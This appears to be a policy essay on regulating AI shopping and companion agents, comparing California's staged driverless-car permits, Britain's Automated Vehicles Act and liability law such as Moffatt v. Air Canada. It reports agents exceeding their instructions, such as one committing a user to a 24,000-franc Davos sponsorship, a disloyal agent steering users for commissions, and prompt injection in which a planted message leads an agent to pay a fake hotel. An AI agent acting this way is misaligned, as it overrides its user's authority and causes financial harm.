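Driverless cars are like AI agents in that a software update can change how they behave, and no test covers every situation they will meet. California therefore allows driverless cars onto public roads in steps. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then offers the service to the public. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company responsible for how each car drives. Regulators could apply both ideas to AI agents, although an agent's bad purchase is much harder to notice than a car crash.

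### California's three permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised its rules on 28 April 2026, as described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must first test its cars under controlled conditions that imitate the roads it wants to use. It then needs three permits in turn:

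1. A permit to test on public roads with a trained driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over.
2. A permit to test with nobody in the driver's seat, while staff monitor the car remotely.
3. A permit to deploy the car, which means operating it outside a testing programme.

The company must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires it to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, and bars it from charging passengers during testing. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test trucks in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

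Few companies have reached the third step. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that had received one to test without a driver, and three that had received one to deploy without a driver.

Under this licensing system, the DMV must be satisfied that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk before it approves deployment. The main document it reviews is a description of the company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. The description must cover remote assistance, cybersecurity, incident investigation and how the company tests for dangerous situations, including ones nobody has yet identified. The DMV may consult outside experts, but the company writes the argument and selects much of the evidence.

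Meeting the mileage requirement is, on its own, weak evidence that a car is safe. In the cities where Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, operates, human drivers have roughly four injury crashes per million miles, or 0.2 per 50,000 miles. By the rule of three used above for clean test runs, a car that completes 50,000 miles without an injury crash could still have a true rate of 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate. The test miles can expose gross faults, but showing that the car is safe requires other evidence and data from after deployment.

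### Limits attached to a permit

Each permit applies to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive. For example, a company might restrict its cars to certain city streets in dry weather at speeds below 45 miles per hour. The company must certify that the car cannot drive itself outside this domain, so the domain is a hard limit if the company builds the restriction properly.

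The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get new approval before it enters a new area, uses a new type of road, raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour, changes its operating hours or removes a weather restriction. For an ordinary car, the company must submit an updated safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles. The list does not include replacing the driving software, so a company can change how its cars drive without a new application if the permitted conditions stay the same. A similar rule for AI agents would not have required new approval for the model change that made Gemini prefer different products in the mock shop.

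The DMV can also tighten a permit by reducing the fleet, the area or the hours, or by requiring a safety driver to return. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete. The company can get a hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV therefore does not have to prove what caused a fault before it restricts the cars.

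Expanding the permitted area can be slow, partly because a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether driverless cars may carry paying passengers. In northern California, Waymo could operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose until the DMV enlarged its area on 21 November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Waymo then asked the CPUC to approve a passenger safety plan for the larger area (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). The CPUC approved the plan on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (CPUC, 2026).

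### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had reached the highest permit stage by 2023. That August, the utilities commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She was seriously injured.

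Cruise met DMV officials the next day and played a video. The DMV later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the full video clearly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm blamed bad judgement and hostility towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

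The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later.

Losing the right to operate plainly hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state utilities commission, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was probably not the only reason.

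Cruise had supplied the evidence required at every step before the crash. To learn what the car had done in the few seconds after the crash, officials depended on Cruise to point it out to them.

### Records the DMV can now demand

The 2026 rules reduce this dependence. The DMV can demand camera footage, sensor data and the software's commands to the brakes and steering. It can suspend a permit after 30 days' notice if a company submits incorrect or misleading information or fails to answer a request. It can suspend the permit immediately if the company misrepresents the safety of its driving system. Companies must also report their mileage, system failures and stranded cars every quarter. The mileage is needed to judge whether the number of failures is high for the distance driven.

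The requirement that a recorder in the car store sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision would have been little help in the Cruise case, because the dragging came afterwards. The DMV could still ask for later footage if it knew to ask and the company had kept it. An audit log for an agent should also cover what happened after an error, such as whether the agent tried to cancel a wrong booking or made a second one.

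Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Emergency officials can order companies to clear an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. A further rule penalises companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

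### Waymo's removal from the freeways

The DMV used its power to narrow Waymo's permit in November 2026. Waymo had tested on freeways for years before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In May 2026 its cars drove into construction zones, and the company issued a recall and paused freeway rides until later that year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

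On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The department said it did so because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban covers both driverless testing and public rides (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car, but it must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return without one (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

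Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incident. The restriction applied only to the type of road where the fault appeared, so rides on ordinary streets continued. If an AI agent kept booking flights for the wrong dates, a regulator could similarly withdraw its permission to book flights but still let it buy groceries. Waymo's fault recurred after a recall and a pause, which shows that approval for a new driving condition cannot be final.

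### Driverless and human crash rates

The strongest evidence that some driverless cars are safer than human drivers comes from Waymo. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Potter cites more recent Waymo figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

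Waymo produced these estimates, and human crash rates are uncertain because people do not report every minor crash. But under-reporting alone cannot easily explain such a large gap. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also found a large gap. Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

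Waymo released its cars in stages, starting in a few areas, so researchers could compare them with people driving on similar streets in the same cities. The fleet then grew until it had driven enough miles to measure injuries. At four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 227 over 56.7 million miles, but only 0.2 over the 50,000 miles of a testing phase. Federal rules also required companies to report crashes, so outsiders could check the count.

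The published comparison covers city streets but not freeways, so it could not have shown that Waymo was ready for construction zones on Route 101. A recurring fault is also not acceptable just because the average crash rate is low.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Act sets a safety standard for the car and identifies who is responsible for it. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads become safer overall. This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's comparison uses average human crash rates, so it would not by itself show that a car meets the British standard.

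Before a car may legally drive itself, a company must become its authorised self-driving entity. The company may be the carmaker or the software developer, but it must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to keep the car safe throughout its use. It answers to the regulator for how the car drives. If the car repeatedly runs red lights, the company must fix the problem, and the regulator can fine it or suspend the authorisation. A licensed operator must also oversee any journey with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, such as a robotaxi ride.

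A person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If the car speeds while driving itself, the user has not committed an offence. The user must still deal with matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car gives a proper warning and enough time to respond. An AI agent's request for confirmation resembles this warning. It would be fair to hold the user responsible for ignoring a clear request, but not for an error the agent never revealed.

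The Act's duty of candour addresses the problem in the Cruise case. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it had to provide. The offence is more serious if it leads to a death or serious injury. The company must nominate a manager who is responsible for the information and can also face prosecution. Separate inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong rather than to assign blame, which may encourage engineers to speak openly.

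Most of this is still untested. The Act became law in May 2024, but it depends on detailed regulations and the safety principles. As of June 2025, the government planned small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027. The duty of candour looks well designed, but there is no record yet of whether it makes companies more open.

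### Releasing an agent in stages

A shopping agent could climb a similar ladder. At first the user would approve every purchase, much as a safety driver supervises a test car. The operator would then raise both the number of users and the agent's powers as evidence accumulated. The figures here are only an illustration:

| Stage | Users | What the agent may do | Most it could spend in a month without approval |
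|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Fill the basket, but the user pays | Nothing |
| 2 | 20,000 | Buy refundable goods, up to $200 a month per user | $4 million |
| 3 | 500,000 | Also book refundable travel, up to $500 a month per user | $250 million |
| 4 | No limit | Buy within caps that each user chooses | No fixed maximum |

The last column is the number of users multiplied by the monthly spending cap. This total matters because a single planted message or faulty update could affect every user at once. The spending cap limits how much each household can lose, and a cap on users is needed to limit the total. China's user thresholds for companion chatbots trigger an assessment but do not stop a service from adding users while officials review it.

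To move from stage 2 to stage 3, the operator might have to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 purchases goes seriously wrong. By the rule of three, this would take about 30,000 randomly chosen purchases without a serious error. At two minutes each, comparing these purchases with the users' requests would take a reviewer 1,000 hours. A large operator could easily afford that, but a start-up might find it expensive, so agents that only fill baskets could stay at stage 1 without the review.

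For companion chatbots, the stages would limit features as well as users. An operator could first offer the service only to adults and without long-term memory, then add memory after a randomised comparison showed no increase in dependence. Opening the service to teenagers would be a separate step, like moving driverless cars from city streets to freeways.

One company should be responsible for the agent at every stage. This would normally be the operator, which deals with the users and can switch the agent off. But a small shop that rents an agent cannot repair the model inside it, so the regulator could accept the developer as the responsible company, as Britain may accept a software developer instead of a carmaker. The responsible company should control updates, keep the audit logs and have a legal duty to report serious incidents, with unedited records available to the regulator.

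### No human baseline, few witnesses and cheap copies

Nobody has measured how often a careful and competent person books the wrong hotel. An operator could give the same 1,000 requests to paid human assistants and to the agent, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which was which. This comparison would work for dates and prices, but less well for taste. A companion chatbot has no obvious human equivalent, since a friend, a therapist and an evening alone would each set a different standard. Regulators would do better to judge companions by randomised trials like the one outlined earlier.

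Hidden errors are a more serious problem. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report or an insurance claim, and the police incident on Interstate 280 became known through a video, but a user may not notice a bad purchase. If 20,000 users each made eight purchases in a month and 1 in 10,000 purchases went seriously wrong, there would be 16 serious errors. If users noticed and reported only one in ten of these, the operator would expect 1.6 reports and have a 20% chance of receiving none. Complaints are therefore too weak a basis for widening a permit. The regulator should choose the purchases for review itself, using records from card issuers as well as the operator's logs, so that an operator cannot leave out the bad ones.

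The cost of cars slows a robotaxi company's growth even without a legal limit. Waymo's recall for the construction-zone fault, for example, covered nearly 4,000 cars. An agent can reach millions of people as soon as its operator allows it, as Muse's rapid growth suggests, so a rule would have to limit how quickly agents gain users. The rule would also have to count users across companies, because ten operators with 20,000 users each could all rent the same model and share its faults.

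The same speed makes staged permits less burdensome for agents than for cars. At stage 2, the 20,000 users would make 160,000 purchases in a month, more than enough for the review, so an operator could finish a stage in weeks. The regulator would have to decide equally quickly, and the nine months that passed between Waymo's two approvals would be too long.

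## Who pays when an agent errs: Air Canada's chatbot and later law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes one company responsible for how each driverless car drives. No company has the same responsibility for a consumer AI agent, so people who lose money through an agent must rely on general rules of contract, negligence and payments. Those rules work fairly well when the agent acts for a business, because the business usually has to pay, but customers may well bear the loss when the agent acts for them.

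### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. Its answer linked to a web page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare both ways, applied for the lower fare within a week and exchanged emails with the airline until February. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

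In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) repeats a press report that quotes it as the airline's own words.

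Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation and found all five of its elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, since customers have no reason to think one part of a website less reliable than another.
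5. This reliance cost Moffatt money.

The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Two C$10 arithmetic errors in the decision made the award C$20 too low.

The case establishes little more than that a business is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would have been reasonable. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so the case leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. The chatbot only gave advice, and Moffatt made the booking.

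The ruling binds only Air Canada and Moffatt. The tribunal handles small claims and sits below the courts of British Columbia, so those courts do not have to follow its decisions, and its own members may decide the next case differently. In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental step from earlier cases, in which people were held responsible for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

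### Agents that act for a business

Authorities with more power than the tribunal have since taken the same position. Britain's CMA holds firms responsible for their agents as for their employees in its guidance, and it can fine a firm without first going to court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that these new direct enforcement powers cover agents' conduct. The CMA also tells firms to have an experienced person regularly review what an agent tells customers about refunds. Such a review could have caught Air Canada's error, because the chatbot contradicted the airline's own web page.

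The FTC has been more reluctant to act early. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a House committee that "we address problems as they arise", according to The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*. On 25 September 2026 he rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy could protect the company behind it. He argued that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story".

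In the column *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan infers from a speech that companies now face a de facto federal standard for keeping logs, but the FTC has not made this a rule. The FTC has also limited how far it will pursue toolmakers. In 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself or had reason to know its users would break the law. A shop that deceives customers through an agent is therefore much more exposed to FTC action than the developer that supplied the agent.

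California has written part of this principle into law. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument, so the law is mainly preventive. The enacted text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which two business groups had feared the bill would exclude.

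Claimants must therefore still prove their case, and a company can argue that it could not have foreseen the error. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the law requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable. Agents have publicly exceeded their instructions often enough that an operator should expect such errors, even if nobody could predict the particular mistake.

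### When the agent works for the customer

Ferguson's comparison with a tool is less helpful to a consumer whose own agent makes a mistake, because the consumer gave the tool its instructions. For example, the user who asked an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" might have expected to pay about $300, but the agent might have booked a non-refundable room for $900.

She probably has a binding contract with the hotel. Under US federal law, software can form a contract for someone if its action is legally attributable to that person. She gave the agent her card and told it to book, so a court would probably attribute the booking to her. Most states have adopted a uniform law that lets people undo certain errors in automated transactions, but it covers errors people make when dealing with someone else's software, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. It does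 not clearly cover an error by the person's own agent, and New York has not adopted it.

The general law of mistake helps her only in limited circumstances. A court may release a party who entered a contract because of a serious mistake if the other party had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A hotel that charges $900 for a room has no reason to think that a guest who pays it is mistaken. The hotel would have reason to suspect a mistake if the agent had booked 90 rooms for one guest.

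In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault led programs on both sides to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the winning side's programmer had known and believed, and held that the exchange should not have reversed the trades. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but it would be hard to apply to a language model, whose developer never considered the details of a particular deal, such as hotel prices in New York.

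She also cannot rely on a right to change her mind. Consumers in the EU and Britain can return most goods bought online within 14 days, including a kettle that an agent ordered by mistake, but this right excludes hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

She might have a better claim against the operator, especially if she had set a price limit and the agent ignored it. In Britain, a company that sells a service to consumers must perform it with reasonable care and skill, and cannot exclude that duty in its terms. American operators often limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid, which would be nothing if the agent was free to use. If she had not set a price limit, the operator could also argue that the agent did what she asked.

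*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a real dispute of this kind. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

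Yao proposes asking where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. If the agent made a major commitment without asking for approval, responsibility should shift towards the company that designed it, much as an employer may not be liable for an employee who abandons the job for a private errand. This would help the man in Davos, because he had not asked for sponsorship. The hotel user has a weaker case because she did ask for a room, and the unstated price is open to dispute. A confirmation screen would also be useful evidence under this test, since a user who has approved $900 cannot easily say that she never authorised it.

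### Whether the bank has to refund her

US law limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised payments, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if they notify the bank in time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The hotel payment probably does not count as unauthorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and bank transfers, presumes a payment is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. She can withdraw permission by notifying her bank, but that only protects her from later payments. Under the regulation, a transfer is also unauthorised only if the consumer received no benefit from it, and she got a room.

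Some of the banks' lawyers are less confident. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly insure agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also requires banks to correct "errors", including incorrect transfers. The more natural reading is that a transfer is incorrect if the bank moves the wrong amount, and here it paid exactly what the hotel charged. The CBA, the trade association of US consumer banks, says it is uncertain how the 1978 payments law applies to agents. It also says that law's limits on losses gave people the confidence to use electronic payments. Shoppers may want similar protection before they trust agents with larger sums.

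Fraud through prompt injection is harder to classify because the law was written to deal with stolen cards and passwords, and this fraud involves neither. If a planted message makes the agent pay a fake hotel, the bank can argue that the user's own agent sent the money, while the user can argue that a thief caused the payment and that she received nothing for it.

Card networks may decide many of these disputes before any court does, as FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* predicts. Their chargeback rules, which let a bank take a disputed payment back from the seller, can help a consumer who has no legal right to a refund. But a chargeback over the $900 room would take the money from a hotel that did nothing wrong. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses between seller, card issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved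 except in straightforward fraud. Worldpay has a stake in how those losses are divided because it processes payments for sellers.

### The chain from user to developer

Who should pay depends on what went wrong, and small changes to the hotel example move the loss from one party to another.

| What happened | Strongest claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| She set no price and the agent paid $900 | Perhaps none | The instruction allowed it |
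| She set a $300 limit and the agent ignored it | Against the operator | Its terms may limit what it owes |
| The hotel advertised a pool it does not have | Against the hotel | Proving what the page showed the agent |
| The hotel charged the card twice | Against the hotel or the bank | Little, since statements show it |
| A planted message led to a fake hotel | Against the bank or the operator | Whether she authorised the payment |

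An operator that compensates a customer may want to recover the money from the developer whose model failed, but its contract with the developer may prevent this. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), which argues for strict liability for catastrophic harm, objects to such contracts, and so does Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US bill, would ease this problem by letting people sue developers for product liability. A company that only deploys the AI could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would be fair to the travel site, but could leave the hotel user suing a large and distant developer over $600.

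### What an audit log can prove

Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot. Someone whose agent shops unattended has no screenshot, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that the agent's own record may be the only record of the terms it saw. The operator usually holds that record, even though the operator may be the defendant.

Signed payment mandates fill only part of this gap, because they do not show whether the decision behind a payment was sound. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) cites an attack on Google's protocol in which a planted instruction influenced the agent before anyone signed, so the manipulated purchase carried a valid signature.

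A useful log of an agent's purchase would record the payment, the user's exact words, the permissions and limits in force, the offers and terms the agent saw, any confirmation, and what the agent did after an error. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) lists strong audit logs among the safeguards for a shopping agent. It also calls for clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions, but does not specify who should bear it.

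Logs can contain private messages and health details, so the operator should not keep them forever or show them to everyone in a dispute. An operator could also lose or alter an entry that hurts its case. To discourage this, a law could require the operator to give the user a copy at the time of each purchase, and let a court infer that a record missing from the operator's copy would have hurt the operator. When Air Canada produced no evidence of its bereavement fare, tribunal member Rivers similarly inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure.

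### The EU's new product liability directive

In Europe, a person injured by defective software will soon have a stronger claim. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless.

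A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A company remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, a rule that suits an agent whose model changes every month. The developer of a faulty model can be liable along with the company that built it into a product, and neither can avoid this liability by contract.

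The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can also have it presumed. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

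None of this helps the hotel user, because the directive excludes pure financial loss, such as an extra $600 for a room. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It could apply if an agent deletes someone's family photographs, orders food containing an ingredient its user is allergic to, or worsens a diagnosed depression. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the product liability rules in India's consumer law also exclude economic loss, and that the law does not cover free services, which include many chatbots.

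A second EU measure, the AI liability directive, might have helped people recover financial losses. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have made it easier to prove ordinary negligence claims under national law, some of which cover such losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who had led the European Parliament's work on it, objected, and consumer groups asked for new rules. A study for the Parliament later that year recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, a category that would still leave out an ordinary hotel agent or text companion.

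Another proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, may apply to them first. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, the Act that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 includes an article on contracts made by AI agents. It would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control the agent.

### Can liability replace testing before release?

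The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A good argument for this approach is that a developer knows its agent better than any official does, and a company that must pay for every error has a reason to prevent errors that no regulator has thought of. Liability also doesn't delay products, and it covers new updates without anyone having to rewrite a test.

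The argument depends on injured people noticing the harm, suing and winning, and on the company being able to pay. The economist Steven Shavell made this point in 1984, when he compared liability with safety regulation. Most of these conditions are poorly met when consumer agents cause harm.

Small, scattered losses are the clearest example. What an operator can expect to pay is

expected payout = number of losses × average loss × share that lead to a successful claim

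In the earlier example of the two New York hotels, a disloyal agent cost its users $10 a night over a million nights and earned its operator $21 million in commissions. If one loss in a thousand led to a successful claim, the operator would pay $10,000 in total. Each successful claimant would have to receive $21,000 for a $10 loss to cancel out the commissions. Class actions can combine small claims, but many American companies' terms require customers to take disputes to an arbitrator individually. Moffatt had a screenshot and a much larger loss, and still needed 15 months to recover C$650.88.

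Health harms are larger but harder to prove. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a product multiplies a risk by R, the probability that it caused any particular case, on the statistics alone, is

1 − 1/R

In the earlier illustration, where a chatbot update doubled severe crises, the probability that the update caused any given crisis is exactly 50%, which is not quite enough to prove causation. The operator might not lose a single case on statistical evidence, however many users the update harmed. A family would need more specific evidence, such as a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged a suicide attempt. A randomised comparison before full release could detect the same increase without identifying which users the update harmed.

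The company must also be able to pay. If a faulty update made an agent waste $200 for each of 20,000 users, the operator would owe $4 million, which could bankrupt a start-up. Its customers would then get little, and its founders would have had less reason to be careful because they knew they could not lose more than the company had.

Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, as California's $5 million requirement does for companies testing driverless cars. Insurers might also require tests, spending caps and logs before covering an agent, or charge more without them. But insurers need loss records to set a price, and few exist for shopping agents. They also prefer risks that don't all materialise at once, and one faulty model can affect every operator that rents it on the same day. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all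 if those companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

Stricter liability would solve only some of these problems. Stanciuc reports that a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Claimants would no longer have to show what careful testing looks like, a question *Moffatt* left open, but they would still have to discover the loss and trace it to the agent.

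Testing rules can also help injured people prove their claims. Under the EU directive, breaching a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption of defect, but this applies to a test only if the law requires it. If the EU required companion chatbots to pass a test for how they respond to suicidal users, a family could rely on a failed or missing test in court. Legislators would have to be careful about giving companies legal protection for passing a test. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified AI systems a presumption against liability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If the tests were as unreliable as the current ones for agents, such a presumption could protect a company from claims over faults its test had missed.
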